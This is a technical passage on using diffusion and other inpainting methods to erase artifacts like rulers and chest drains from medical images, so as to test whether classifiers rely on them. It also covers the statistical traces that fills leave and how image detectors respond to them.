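In an invented example, a photograph with a ruler scores 0.70 for malignancy, and versions with the ruler filled in five different ways score 0.52, 0.58, 0.61, 0.63 and 0.66. Their average is 0.60, so the measured gap is 0.10. With only one of these fills, the gap could have been as small as 0.04 or as large as 0.18.

The average has to be taken over the classifier's scores, not over the pictures. If the border of a mole could lie in either of two places, averaging the pictures produces a blurred band that no real skin has, and the classifier may react to the blur.

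Averaging does not recover the true photograph x*. If the inpainter's distribution is correct, x* is like one more sample from it. Let s be the standard deviation of the scores between fills. The difference between f(x*) and F then has a standard deviation of

s√(1 + 1/K)

In the example, s is about 0.053. The uncertainty is 0.075 with one fill and 0.058 with five, and more fills can't bring it below 0.053. Extra fills reduce the random error from sampling, but they add no information about what this ruler covered. Averaging over many photographs does help, because the fill errors then tend to cancel, again provided that the distribution is correct. Chang and colleagues accept that their method, too, can be no better than the generator's model of the hidden pixels.

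An inpainter that samples from p(h | v) can paint the ruler back in, because a ruler is one of the things that could lie under the mask. Removing the artifact requires sampling from p(h | v, no artifact), which an inpainter trained on photographs with rulers does not do automatically.

Averaging over fills requires an inpainter whose fills vary. Many inpainters are generative adversarial networks, which are trained against a second network that classifies images as real or generated. Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022) point out in *RePaint* that most of these inpainters tend to return the same fill every time.

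### Generated fills compared with grey and blurred ones

Before generated fills, researchers usually covered a region with grey, blur or random noise to test whether a classifier relied on it. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) compared these covers with DeepFill, a generative adversarial inpainter, by replacing the whole bird in each of 1,000 photographs. The classifier identified 92.3 percent of the intact birds correctly. Its accuracy fell to 26.4 percent when the bird was blurred, 13.3 percent when it was covered with grey, 8.9 percent when it was inpainted and 4.4 percent when it was covered with noise.

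Filling with blur or grey leaves the outline of the bird visible, which probably explains some of the correct answers. A patch of noise can disturb a classifier no matter what it covers, so the low figure for noise does not make noise the best choice.

Agarwal and Nguyen also measured this kind of disturbance by moving a patch of 53 by 53 pixels across 1,000 images and recording how much the correct label's probability changed while the patch lay outside the object. A grey patch changed it by 0.09 on average and an inpainted patch by 0.04. In one photograph of a freight car, greying out parts of the background lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.003, although the car was still in view. When they greyed out random pieces of 200 images, the classifier assigned about 20.5 percent of the results to three labels: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-woods (a mushroom). When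 they inpainted the pieces instead, the labels were spread almost evenly.

A grey box over a ruler would therefore cause a large fill error, and a generated fill should cause a smaller one. Some of the remaining 0.04 comes from removing real evidence rather than from fill error, because backgrounds help to identify objects.

Chang and colleagues found the same advantage when they masked random pixels in 1,000 images. Random gaps rarely hide the whole object, so a good fill should leave the score for the correct label high. The two generative models they tested did this much better than grey, blur or noise.

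### How a diffusion model draws an image

Most recent work on medical images uses diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (Mangussi, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies published since 2023. Artifact removal was one of the main uses, but most studies concerned magnetic resonance imaging and computed tomography. The field has no standard benchmarks, and few studies validate their method across clinical settings, so good results on brain scans are weak evidence that a method can remove rulers from skin images.

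Training starts from a real image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε

The step number t runs from 0 to T, and ᾱₜ falls from 1 to almost 0, so x_T is practically pure noise. A neural network receives xₜ and t and predicts the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between its prediction ε̂ and the true ε. Solving the equation for the image gives an estimate of the clean picture:

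x̂ₜ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε̂)/√ᾱₜ

For example, when a pixel has a value of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, the noise is −0.5 and ᾱₜ = 0.64, the noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the network predicts noise of −0.4, the estimate of the original value is (0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4)/0.8 = 0.425, close to the true 0.5.

When the noise is strong, many clean pictures fit the same xₜ, and the estimate is close to a blurred average of them. The model therefore starts with pure noise and works in small steps, each time removing a little noise and adding a smaller amount of fresh noise, until t reaches 0. Each run comes out differently because the starting noise and the fresh noise are random.

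### RePaint

RePaint uses an ordinary diffusion model to inpaint without further training, and it works directly on pixels. Because the model isn't trained on masks, the same model can fill the hole left by a thin hair or a wide ruler. As before, m is 1 inside the hole. One pass from step t to step t − 1 goes as follows.

1. Add noise to the original photograph x, at the level of step t − 1. This gives the known region:

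   k = √ᾱₜ₋₁ x + √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) ε

2. Use the diffusion model to remove one step of noise from the current image xₜ. Call the result u.

3. Join the two with the mask:

   xₜ₋₁ = (1 − m)k + m u

4. Add one step of noise to the joined image, which returns it to step t:

   xₜ = √αₜ xₜ₋₁ + √(1 − αₜ) ε', where αₜ = ᾱₜ/ᾱₜ₋₁

5. Repeat the first four operations several times, omitting the fourth on the last repeat, and then continue from step t − 1.

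At the final step ᾱ₀ is 1, so k equals the original photograph. RePaint therefore returns every pixel outside the mask unchanged, without a separate restoration step.

The repeats are needed because step 1 ignores the content of the hole, so the known and generated regions can disagree after every join. Lugmayr and colleagues show a photograph of a dog in which a single pass filled the hole with fur that had the right texture but made no sense in the picture. Returning the joined image to step t lets the model process both parts together and adjust the fill to its surroundings. Their final version goes back ten steps at a time instead of one and makes ten repeats.

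Extra computing time alone doesn't explain the improvement. On 32 test images, four repeats lowered the LPIPS distance to the true image from 0.168 to 0.134. Using the same time for four times as many denoising steps lowered it only to 0.161.

A realistic fill can still be far from the original image. With wide masks on everyday photographs, viewers preferred RePaint's fills to those of LaMa, a generative adversarial inpainter, and LaMa got 42.4 percent of the votes. But LaMa's fills were closer to the original images, with an LPIPS of 0.105 compared with 0.134 for RePaint.

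When averaging over many fills, how close each fill is to the original matters less than whether the fills vary as much as the truth does. Raj and Esha (2026), in *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors*, tested this on images of energy readings from a particle detector. They hid a block of 8 by 8 pixels in each of 1,000 images, drew 50 fills per image, and measured how many standard deviations the true mean of the block lay from the average of the fills. Over all the images, a perfect sampler would give an average of 0 and a spread of 1. RePaint gave 0.01 and 1.09. DDNM, a simpler algorithm, gave 0.01 and 1.03 in about a tenth of the time. DDRM, a third algorithm, gave −0.36 and 1.24, so its fills were biased and too similar to one another.

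Raj and Esha generated the test images with the same diffusion model that made the fills, so their results measure only the errors of the sampling algorithms. Fills in photographs of skin would also reflect errors in what the model has learned.

RePaint is also slow. In *GuidPaint*, Wang, Liu and Geng (2025) measured 183 seconds for one image on a single graphics card. At that speed, 20 fills for each of 500 photographs would take about three weeks.

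### Latent diffusion inpainting

Latent diffusion models save time by working on a compressed version of the image. An encoder network E converts the image x into a smaller grid of numbers z = E(x), called the latent, and a decoder network D converts a latent back into an image. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used model of this type, each cell of the latent grid corresponds to a block of 8 by 8 pixels.

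Inpainting then takes five steps.

1. Blank out the artifact in the photograph and encode the whole image. Without the blanking, traces of the artifact could enter the neighbouring cells.

2. Shrink the mask to the latent grid. A cell should count as masked if any of its pixels do, so a hair 4 pixels wide gets a mask at least 8 pixels wide.

3. Fill the masked cells with noise and remove it step by step. Some methods keep the other cells fixed by joining the two regions at every step, as RePaint does. Others use a network that receives the encoded photograph and the mask as additional inputs.

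4. Decode the whole grid into a new image.

5. Copy the original pixels back everywhere outside the mask.

The last step is the pixel restoration described earlier. Some software omits it, so researchers should subtract the edited image from the original to check that it was done.

The gain in speed is large. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used a version of Stable Diffusion to edit chest X-rays in under 2 seconds each on a consumer graphics card, although it follows a text prompt and uses no mask.

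A network that receives the photograph as an additional input can work out most of the noise during training by subtracting the photograph from the noisy image, which requires no knowledge of tissue. *PCaPaint* (2026), which concerns adding lesions to prostate scans, found that an existing model had learned this shortcut and reproduced the healthy scan when the blanked region had a constant value. The problem is worse with smaller masks, because subtraction then gives the right answer for almost the whole image. It could therefore also affect the removal of hairs and calipers, whose masks are small. Filling the blanked region with noise instead of a constant makes the shortcut less successful in training, which pushes the network more strongly toward the intended task.

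### FastDiME

RePaint and latent inpainting both need a mask, but some artifacts are hard to outline. A pacemaker's wires cross the chest, and a drain can be barely visible against the ribs. The FastDiME method of Weng and colleagues finds the region to edit automatically. It steers a diffusion model with a second classifier, the guide, which learns to recognise only the artifact. The guide has to be separate from the frozen classifier under test, because an edit steered by the tested classifier would change whatever that classifier uses, including the disease.

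FastDiME starts from a partly noised copy of the photograph instead of pure noise, so the overall layout survives. In the medical-image experiments, it started at step 160 of 400. At each step, the algorithm estimates the clean image x̂ₜ and computes a loss with two parts. One part is large while the guide still detects the artifact, and the other grows with the difference between x̂ₜ and the original. The algorithm then uses the gradient of this loss to shift the next denoising step toward an image with a lower loss.

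An earlier method, DiME, ran a complete second diffusion process at every step to get a clean image for the guide. FastDiME uses the one-step estimate instead, which reduced the time for five face photographs from about 219 seconds to 14.

The mask comes from comparing the clean estimate with the original photograph x:

Mₜ = δ(x̂ₜ, x)

Here δ takes the difference at each pixel, rescales it, sets every pixel above a threshold to 1 and the rest to 0, and dilates the result. Let nₜ be the original photograph with noise added to the level of step t. The algorithm then replaces both current images:

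xₜ becomes Mₜ xₜ + (1 − Mₜ) nₜ

x̂ₜ becomes Mₜ x̂ₜ + (1 − Mₜ) x

A mask restores pixels that have hardly changed to their original values, so only the strongly changed region can still be edited. The mask can change from one step to the next. Early estimates of the clean image are blurred and differ from the original almost everywhere, so masking begins halfway through the process, at step 80 for medical images.

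An earlier method, ACE, also limited its changes to a small region, but only afterwards, in a separate run of RePaint. Weng and colleagues avoided the separate run because RePaint receives no signal from the guide. It fills the hole with anything that fits the surroundings, so it could restore a ruler that the first stage had erased. FastDiME keeps the guide active while the mask is in use.

The mask shows where the image changed, which isn't necessarily where the artifact was. For example, it can include part of a mole that the edit lightened. Confining the changes may also make the removal less thorough. On skin images, FastDiME's edits stayed closer to the originals than DiME's, with an average difference of 0.063 against 0.078, but they changed the ruler classifier's confidence less, by an average of 0.37 against 0.52. For chest drains, the change was only 0.22. These averages cover both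 adding and removing artifacts, but such low values suggest that many edits were incomplete. A drain that is still partly visible would make the measured gap too small.

### Redrawn artifacts

A generative model reproduces whatever is common in its training images. If many of those images show suspicious moles next to a ruler, the inpainter may redraw the ruler when it fills a long straight hole beside such a mole. A few tick marks left outside the mask make this more likely. If the ruler reappears, the classifier's score hardly changes, and the test fails to detect even a heavy reliance on rulers.

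The most direct remedy is to train the inpainter only on images without the artifact, so that it approximates p(h | v, no artifact). But photographs without rulers tend to show moles that look less worrying, so the model may learn to draw skin that looks too healthy. The training set should therefore include malignant moles photographed without a ruler.

If there are too few clean images, a researcher can run an artifact detector on every fill and discard those that contain the artifact. If the detector is reliable, the remaining fills follow the model's distribution conditioned on the artifact being absent. An inpainter that redraws the ruler in 40 percent of its fills would need about 33 attempts to produce 20 usable ones. The selection must not depend on the score of the classifier under test, because discarding fills by that score would determine the measured gap in advance.

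### Signs of disease that change with the artifact

Generative models also learn which things appear together. Cooke and colleagues edited chest X-rays using text prompts that each asked for one finding, such as a lung mass. Two radiology readers checked 800 of the results. An enlarged heart appeared unrequested in 35 to 50 percent of the edits for most other findings, and in 92 percent of those for fluid in the lungs, which a weak heart commonly causes. The readers judged about 93 percent of all the images realistic, so an edit can look realistic and still contain this error. The researchers add that edits may also contain changes too subtle for a human to see.

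RoentMod adds findings instead of removing artifacts, but an inpainter with the same weakness could make a collapsed lung look healthy while erasing the drain.

Weng and colleagues reduced the problem by training the guide only on images of diseased patients, so it cannot use the presence of disease to recognise the artifact. The guide can still use the severity of disease if patients with a drain have larger collapses. The diffusion model can also retain the association, because this remedy affects only the guide.

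Restoring the original pixels outside the mask prevents the model from enlarging a heart there. Cooke and colleagues also suggest limiting edits to specific regions to improve RoentMod. But the mask has to be independent of the model's associations. Pérez-García and colleagues found that DiffEdit, an editor that predicts its own masks, sometimes included medical devices in the mask for a disease. Their own editor, RadEdit, uses multiple masks, which can separately mark the areas to change and preserve.

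When disease lies directly under the artifact, any mask that covers the artifact also covers the disease. For a drain that crosses the edge of a collapsed lung, the inpainter's training images need to include drains without collapsed lungs and collapsed lungs without drains. A radiologist who doesn't know the classifier's scores can then check whether the collapse is still visible in the inpainted images. Another disease classifier is a weaker check because it may have learned the same shortcut.

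### Invented lesions

A text prompt can make the model add content, and without a mask the prompt applies to the whole image. Pérez-García and colleagues report that LANCE, an editor controlled only by text, changed the position and shape of the lung border in X-rays. The bone-age study described earlier had a similar result when a general-purpose model redrew children's hands. Using an explicit mask and restoring the original pixels outside it prevents such changes there. Inside the mask, an inpainter without a text prompt is safer, because words such as "mole" or "skin lesion" in a prompt can make the model draw a new lesion.

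Large holes cause trouble even without a prompt, because the surrounding pixels give the model little information about the centre. When Agarwal and Nguyen used DeepFill to replace everything but the bird in bird photographs, it painted feathers and beaks into the background. Similarly, a model filling in a wide ruler beside a mole could paint part of a mole over the ruler. The first remedy is a smaller mask, for example one that covers two rulers but not the skin between them. Sampling several fills also helps, because an invented lesion that appears in 2 fills out of 20 has little effect on the average and is easy to find.

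*IS-Diff* (Lyu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to the random starting noise, which can push the fill towards unrelated content. The method first fills the hole with colours sampled from the visible pixels, then mixes in noise. Partway through, it compares the colour histograms inside and outside the hole, and starts again with less noise if they differ too much. This works without retraining, but a close-up of a mole has mostly mole-coloured pixels, and matching them would spread those colours onto healthy skin. When erasing a ruler from plain skin, it would be better to match the nearby skin than the whole photograph.

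Wang and colleagues' GuidPaint uses a classifier to steer the fill towards a chosen class. With half of each photograph missing, this and their other changes lowered the perceptual distance from the original (LPIPS) from RePaint's 0.296 to 0.262. In a test of a skin classifier, however, steering the fill towards "benign" would itself lower the malignancy score, and the researcher would mistake that drop for an effect of removing a ruler from the image. A guiding classifier that recognises only the artifact carries less of this risk.

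### Guides that are fooled

Tiny changes to an image that a person would barely notice can change a neural network's output. Guided editing searches for any change that switches the guide's output from "ruler" to "no ruler", and such a tiny change may be easier to find than one that actually removes the ruler. According to Weng and colleagues, this causes most of the failures in guided editing. Once the output has switched, the guide no longer steers the edit, and the ruler stays in the picture.

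They suggest using an adversarially robust guide, which has been trained on examples of such deceptive changes. An edit usually has to change something visible to alter this guide's output. This remedy suits artifact removal well because replacing the guide leaves the classifier under test unchanged.

Checking each image after the edit catches the failures that remain. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) show each original and its edited copy to a "teacher", who decides whether the edit changed the feature that matters. The teacher can be a person or a model trained on data without the misleading correlation. Bender and colleagues use the answers to retrain the classifier, but the same comparison can screen images for a removal test. The teacher should confirm that the artifact is gone and the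 lesion looks the same. If the teacher is a model, it should differ in design from the guide and be trained separately, because a change that fools one network often fools similar ones.

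## How filled regions differ from real skin and tissue

A fill can match the colour of the surrounding skin and still differ from it in ways a computer can measure. A *fill trace* is any measurable difference between an inpainted image and a real photograph of the same scene, inside or outside the mask. Many fills are too smooth, and a calculation with a few pixels shows why.

### Averaging removes noise

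Cameras add noise to every picture, in the form of small random errors in the pixel values. Suppose that a patch of skin has one uniform colour, and that the noise has a standard deviation of s and is independent from pixel to pixel. An inpainter fills a single missing pixel with the average of its four neighbours. The variances of independent errors add up, and dividing a sum by 4 divides its variance by 16, so the filled pixel has a variance of

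4s²/16 = s²/4

Its standard deviation is s/2, half that of a real pixel.

The contrast is greater for differences between adjacent pixels. The difference between two real neighbours has a variance of s² + s² = 2s², or a standard deviation of 1.41s. Now take a hole of two adjacent pixels, u and v, and fill it harmonically, so that each equals the average of its four neighbours. Let A be the sum of the three real pixels next to u, and B the sum of the three next to v. Then

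u = (A + v)/4

v = (B + u)/4

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives u − v = (A − B)/5. The six real pixels in A − B give it a variance of 6s², so u − v has a variance of 6s²/25 and a standard deviation of 0.49s. If s is 4 brightness levels, neighbouring real pixels typically differ by 5.7 levels and the two filled pixels by 2.0.

Larger holes get smoother fills because more surrounding pixels contribute to each filled one. At the centre of a 3 by 3 pixel hole, harmonic filling leaves noise of only 0.31s. *Beyond Visual Image* (2022) describes skin-lesion software that averages even more widely, replacing each hair pixel with the mean of all unmasked pixels in an 11 by 11 window. If a straight hair 3 pixels wide runs down the middle of the window, 88 pixels contribute to the mean, and its noise is s/√88, or 0.11s. The next filled pixel along the hair shares 80 of those 88 pixels,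 so the two differ by only about 0.045s, a thirtieth of the difference between real neighbours.

Exemplar methods avoid this trace because they copy real pixels, including their noise. But they leave a different trace, because the same noise then appears in two places.

### Skin texture and ultrasound speckle

Real skin also has pores, fine lines and small variations in pigment. Averaging removes details much narrower than the hole, such as pores, but preserves gradual changes that continue on both sides of it, such as a shift from pink to brown.

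Ultrasound images have a grainy texture called speckle, which arises when echoes from many tiny structures in the tissue interfere. According to *Speckle2Self* (2025), researchers usually model speckle with a Rayleigh or Nakagami distribution. Under the Rayleigh model, the standard deviation is about 52 percent of the mean before the scanner compresses the brightness range for display. Averaging four independent values would reduce this to 26 percent.

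But neighbouring speckle pixels aren't independent. *Mask2Restore* (2026) points out that speckle forms clusters of several pixels, unlike the random noise of a camera. If every pair among the four neighbours has a correlation of r, their average has a variance of

s²(1 + 3r)/4

With r = 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.84s instead of 0.5s, so a filled hole one pixel wide would hardly stand out. But the pixels on opposite sides of a caliper mark wider than several grains are almost independent, so averaging them produces a smooth patch in grainy tissue.

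Megahed, Ducharme and colleagues (2025), in *Improved cystic hygroma detection from prenatal imaging using ultrasound-specific self-supervised representation learning*, removed calipers, text and icons from 289 fetal scans. They dilated the mask with a 5 by 5 window and filled it using the Navier–Stokes method. They state that this method preserves the local texture statistics of ultrasound, but they don't report measuring them. The claim is doubtful for wide marks, because the method continues lines of equal brightness and doesn't generate new grain.

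*Combining Bayesian and Deep Learning Methods for the Delineation of the Fan* (2021) describes a different treatment of ultrasound annotations, in which the program fills them using Telea's method and then denoises the whole image. Denoising makes the fill and its surroundings more alike, but it also alters pixels outside the mask, so this treatment suits a removal test only if the unedited image receives the same filter.

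### Statistics that reveal a fill

Local variance measures smoothness directly. For a small window of n pixels with an average brightness of Ī, it is

V = (1/n) Σ (I(q) − Ī)²

where q runs over the pixels in the window. The edge of a mole also raises V, so a fair comparison uses areas of similar colour. *Enhanced Wavelet Scattering Network for image inpainting detection* (2024) applies this idea to everyday pictures by dividing the image into regions of similar colour, estimating the noise patch by patch within each region, and marking the regions where the noise level varies unusually.

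The radially averaged power spectrum separates coarse variation from fine. A Fourier transform expresses the image as a sum of waves with different frequencies f, measured in cycles per pixel. The highest frequency along a row is 0.5, where pixels alternate between light and dark. The power of a wave is its squared amplitude, and averaging the power over all directions gives a single curve S(f). *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (2023) notes that S(f) falls roughly as 1/f² in natural images, so doubling the frequency leaves about a quarter of the power. Independent noise has the same power at every frequency, so it makes up a larger share of the total at high frequencies, and a fill without noise has too little power there. Averaging over directions can hide a trace that runs in only one direction, such as the streaks that interpolation leaves across a hair.

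A noise residual is what remains after subtracting a denoised copy D(I) from the image:

N = I − D(I)

If the denoiser D replaces each pixel with the average of its four neighbours, the residual of uniform real skin has a variance of s² + s²/4 = 1.25s². Inside a harmonic fill, the residual is zero except for rounding, because each filled pixel is set to that average. Forensic programs use better denoisers and also check for the sensor's fixed pattern, which comes from tiny differences in sensitivity between its pixels. A generated fill lacks this pattern.

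Colour covariance describes how the colour channels vary together. For red and green it is

C = (1/n) Σ (R(q) − R̄)(G(q) − Ḡ)

The colour channels in a filled region can be more strongly correlated than in real skin, even if the average colour is correct. Pigment darkens several channels at once, while much of a camera's noise affects each channel separately. Suppose pigment contributes a shared variance of 9 to the red and green channels, and noise adds a separate variance of 4 to each. The correlation between the channels is then 9/13, or 0.69. If averaging in the fill preserves the pigment variance but reduces the noise variance to 1, the correlation rises to 9/10.

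The gradient across the mask edge is the average difference between adjacent pixels on opposite sides of the edge:

G = average of |I(p) − I(q)|, with p inside and q outside

The gradient in a filled region can be too small or too large. If pixel values in real skin vary independently with standard deviation s, the difference between two neighbouring pixels has a standard deviation of 1.41s. When a fill sets a single pixel to the average of its four neighbours, its difference from any one of them has a standard deviation of only 0.87s. The gradient is too large where a fill has the wrong colour or joins badly with its surroundings.

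### Reducing the statistics to one number

Logistic regression, a simple classifier, can combine these measurements. The researcher cuts patches of equal size from fills and from real skin, calculates the statistics for each patch, and trains the classifier on them. Training sets a weight for each statistic, and the classifier converts the weighted sum into a probability that the patch is a fill. Its AUC (the AUROC described earlier) on new patches is the probability that a random filled patch scores higher than a random real one.

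For example, suppose three filled patches score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three real ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The filled patch has the higher score in 8 of the 9 pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

The real patches should come from the same kinds of places as the fills. If the fills lie beside moles and the real patches lie in the corners of photographs, the classifier may learn to detect the corners' darker lighting. All patches from one patient should be in the same set, either training or test, because otherwise the classifier can recognise that patient's skin. An AUC near 0.5 means only that the chosen statistics don't separate fills from real patches, and a neural network may still find a trace that they miss. A high AUC proves that a trace exists, but a diagnostic classifier may ignore it.

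### Inside a diffusion fill and at its edge

Diffusion models can invent pores and pigment, so they don't have to leave the smooth surface of a harmonic fill. Their fills still tend to have too little fine variation. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Order within Chaos*, use this deficit in FLAME, a program that locates AI edits in everyday photographs. FLAME calculates a local discrepancy for each pixel p:

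L(p) = (1/|Nₚ|) Σ tanh(‖I(p) − I(q)‖²/τ²)

Here q runs over Nₚ, the eight pixels around p, and ‖I(p) − I(q)‖² is the sum of the squared differences in red, green and blue. For small values, tanh is nearly equal to its input, and for large ones it levels off at 1, which keeps a strong edge from dominating the result.

The constant τ is 0.004 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is about one level in an 8-bit image. A neighbour that differs by one level in a single channel contributes 0.75, and one that differs by two levels contributes 0.999, so L(p) is low only where many neighbours are almost identical. In the example above, with s at 4 levels, the fill's typical differences of 2 levels in each channel would already bring L(p) close to 1, as in real skin. The formula works best on images with little noise, and plain local variance would be more useful on noisy ones.

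The theory behind FLAME uses the same arithmetic as the averaging example. If each of the three colour channels has independent noise with variance σ², the expected squared difference between two neighbouring real pixels is at least 6σ². Wang and colleagues assume that diffusion fills fall below this minimum because the networks learn coarse structure more readily than random detail. The experiments support this assumption, since FLAME located edits much better when the network received the discrepancy map (a Jaccard index of 0.567 between the predicted and true masks) than when it received the ordinary colour image (0.294).

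FLAME finds the opposite deviation at the edge of the fill, a narrow spike in the differences between neighbouring pixels. These differences are small in a photograph because neighbouring pixels vary together. A latent inpainter joins generated latent cells to cells from the original photograph, and pixels on opposite sides of the join vary together less, so their differences are larger.

Removals were the hardest edits to locate, and erasing a ruler is a removal. For pictures edited with Qwen-Image-Edit, the Jaccard index was 0.187 for removed objects and 0.405 for replaced ones. For Flux.1 Kontext, the figures were 0.165 and 0.371. Wang and colleagues suggest that a generated background resembles its surroundings more closely than a new object does. Saving the images as JPEG files at quality 75 also made edits harder to locate, lowering the average index from 0.416 to 0.329.

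### Outside the mask

A latent diffusion inpainter also leaves traces outside the region it fills, because the whole image passes through its autoencoder.

Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos (2026), in *DiffusionPrint*, compared the power spectra of real patches, real patches that an inpainter had processed but not edited, generated patches, and generated patches that had then been inpainted. They tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and Flux at frequencies from 0.2 to 0.5 cycles per pixel. With all three models, encoding and decoding removed much of the high-frequency content from the real patches and made their spectra more like those of generated patches. Generated patches hardly changed when the same model inpainted them, because they had already been through such a process.

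If the autoencoder has also removed noise from the skin outside the mask, the fill stands out less, and a comparison within the edited image underestimates how far the fill differs from real skin. DiffusionPrint therefore trains a network to ignore this loss and respond only to generated content. A linear classifier using the network's output distinguished real from generated patches with 88.17 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent. The test covered 25 generators, three of which were used to train the network.

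Noise is lost because the autoencoder compresses the image. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a block of 8 by 8 pixels with three colours has 192 values, and the latent stores only 4 numbers for it, too few to record the random error of each pixel. Training penalises squared differences from the original, and the guess with the smallest expected squared error for unrecorded noise is its average, which is zero. The decoder therefore tends to return a cleaner picture than the original.

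Autoencoders show the same pattern on medical scans. *Continuous 3-D Latent Diffusion for Medical Image Generation and Reconstruction* (2026) reports that its decoder for computed tomography (CT) preserves large-scale anatomy but smooths some fine structures and texture. *Foundation VAEs for 3D CT Reconstruction, Augmentation, and Generation* (2026) passed CT scans through an autoencoder trained on everyday images and videos. The differences between the scans and their reconstructions had the same statistics as scanner noise and did not follow the anatomy.

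### The Inpainting Exchange experiment

In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu tested how much programs that detect AI-generated images rely on traces outside the mask. They built 30,000 matched triplets from pictures of faces, streets, indoor scenes and everyday objects. Each triplet contains a real photograph, a version from a standard latent inpainter, and a copy of the inpainted version with the original pixels put back outside the mask. They call this pixel restoration step Inpainting Exchange. The second and third images have identical fills before the final JPEG compression, so a large difference in detection between them must come from the background or from the join.

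The inpainters were Stable Diffusion 1.4, OpenJourney and Kandinsky 2.2, and the masks covered a median of about 4 percent of the image. With the standard versions, 43 percent of the total change in pixel values lay outside the mask.

Most of the detectors that had worked well on standard inpainting failed after the exchange. On an equal mix of real and inpainted images, where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, the detector Corvi2023 fell from 0.942 to 0.554 and the commercial service Hive fell from 0.914 to 0.548. The detectors failed because they accepted the restored images as real; they rarely mistook real photographs for fakes.

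Unlike a standard image, a restored image has the original background and a seam where that background meets the fill. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers made more versions of the images and recorded how often Corvi2023 flagged each version as fake.

| Image | Generated content | Background from autoencoder | Seam | Share flagged as fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | no | no | no | 0.01 |
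| Photograph passed through the autoencoder only | no | yes | no | 0.91 |
| Original pixels inside the mask, inpainted background | no | yes | yes | 0.88 |
| Standard inpainting | yes | yes | no | 0.89 |
| Standard inpainting with original background restored | yes | no | yes | 0.11 |
| RePaint | yes | no | no | 0.10 |

Passing a real photograph through the autoencoder was enough to make the detector flag it as fake, even with no generated object in it. Restoring the original background lowered the share of images flagged as fake by 78 percentage points, while replacing the fill with the original pixels lowered it by only 1. RePaint, which never alters the background, gave almost the same result as restoring it, so the seam seems to matter little. Generated content still has some effect, because the detector flagged both the RePaint images and those with restored backgrounds about ten times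 as often as real photographs.

Other detectors varied in how much they relied on the background. DDA flagged 94 percent of the photographs that had passed only through the autoencoder, and SPAI 61 percent. The background had 36 to 78 times as much influence as the generated content for Corvi2023, DDA and two commercial services, and about twice as much for SPAI and B-Free.

The researchers then measured how much the background's power spectrum had changed after each stage of inpainting. The autoencoder alone produced a spectral distance of 17.9 from the original, which is 97.3 percent of the 18.4 produced by the full process. Running the diffusion model while keeping the background's latent cells fixed raised the distance only to 18.2.

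A linear classifier using only the background's power spectrum separated real photographs from standard inpaintings with an AUC of 0.941. Colour statistics alone gave an AUC of 0.612, and a texture measure alone gave 0.658. Combining all three gave 0.958, so the spectrum contained nearly all the usable information. After restoration, the backgrounds were identical, so the AUC was necessarily 0.500.

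Newer inpainters reduce the problem but don't solve it. FLUX.1 Fill stores 16 numbers for each block, compared with 4 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Corvi2023's accuracy was 0.882 on standard output from FLUX.1 Fill and 0.951 on standard output from Stable Diffusion 1.4. With the original background restored, its accuracy was 0.571 and 0.549, respectively.

People can't reliably find these changes by eye. In one test, 153 participants judged 63.8 percent of the standard inpaintings correctly and 56.2 percent of the restored ones. The difference came mostly from pictures of faces, where the autoencoder had visibly altered features outside the mask. A researcher looking through edited skin photographs could easily miss a change in the background.

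### Preparing the images for a removal test

The direct output of a latent inpainter differs from the original photograph in the artifact, the fill and the noise of the entire background. If a test compares the two images, the measured gap includes any effect of the changed noise on the classifier. Restoring the original pixels outside the filled region removes this difference in noise and takes almost no effort.

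Many inpainters work at a fixed size, such as 512 by 512 pixels, so the software shrinks the photograph and later enlarges the output. The researcher should return the fill to the photograph's full size before restoring the original pixels around it, because restoring them from a shrunken copy would leave a resampled background.

Some software does the restoration itself if the user selects the right option. Corvi2023 had an accuracy of 0.951 on the default output of Diffusers, a widely used programming library. Its accuracy fell to 0.567 with the option that crops the picture around the mask, and it was 0.581 on images from Photoshop's Generative Fill.

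Adding artificial noise to inpainted images is a poor substitute for restoring them. Nebioglu and colleagues denoised the standard inpaintings and then added noise that imitated the statistics of a camera sensor. Corvi2023's accuracy fell only to 0.833, compared with 0.554 for the restored images. The researchers attribute the difference to the sensor's fixed pattern and the blocks left by JPEG compression, which random noise can't reproduce.

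Both images of a pair should also be saved the same way. Photographs are usually JPEG files, while generated images are often saved in the lossless PNG format, so a classifier could distinguish them by compression alone. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* avoided this by saving every image as a JPEG with identical settings. A common mistake in removal tests is to open a JPEG photograph, erase the ruler and save the result as a new JPEG, so that the edited copy has been compressed twice and the original only once.

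Saving the edited and unedited images as PNG files avoids a second JPEG compression. If JPEG is necessary, the researcher should save the unedited image again with the same settings. Some pixels just outside the mask will still differ, because JPEG compresses the picture in small blocks and those pixels share a block with part of the fill.

These precautions protect the background but don't change the fill. Restoration can even make the fill stand out more, because it returns the original noise to the surrounding skin. Blending the edge softens the seam, but it extends the edit beyond the mask or mixes the artifact's pixels back into the fill. In the Inpainting Exchange experiment, seven ways of joining the fill to the background all gave detection accuracies between 0.53 and 0.62, so elaborate blending brought no clear benefit.

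### Evidence from medical images

No one appears to have published measurements of the noise level or power spectrum inside inpainted regions of dermoscopic images. Studies of hair removal instead score the fill against a clean original. *An Encoder-Decoder CNN for Hair Removal in Dermoscopic Images* (2020) used nine error measures on 185 images, and Ashour and colleagues used a similar set. Some of these measures, including SSIM, combine local variance with brightness and structure, so you can't tell from a low score whether the fill is too smooth.

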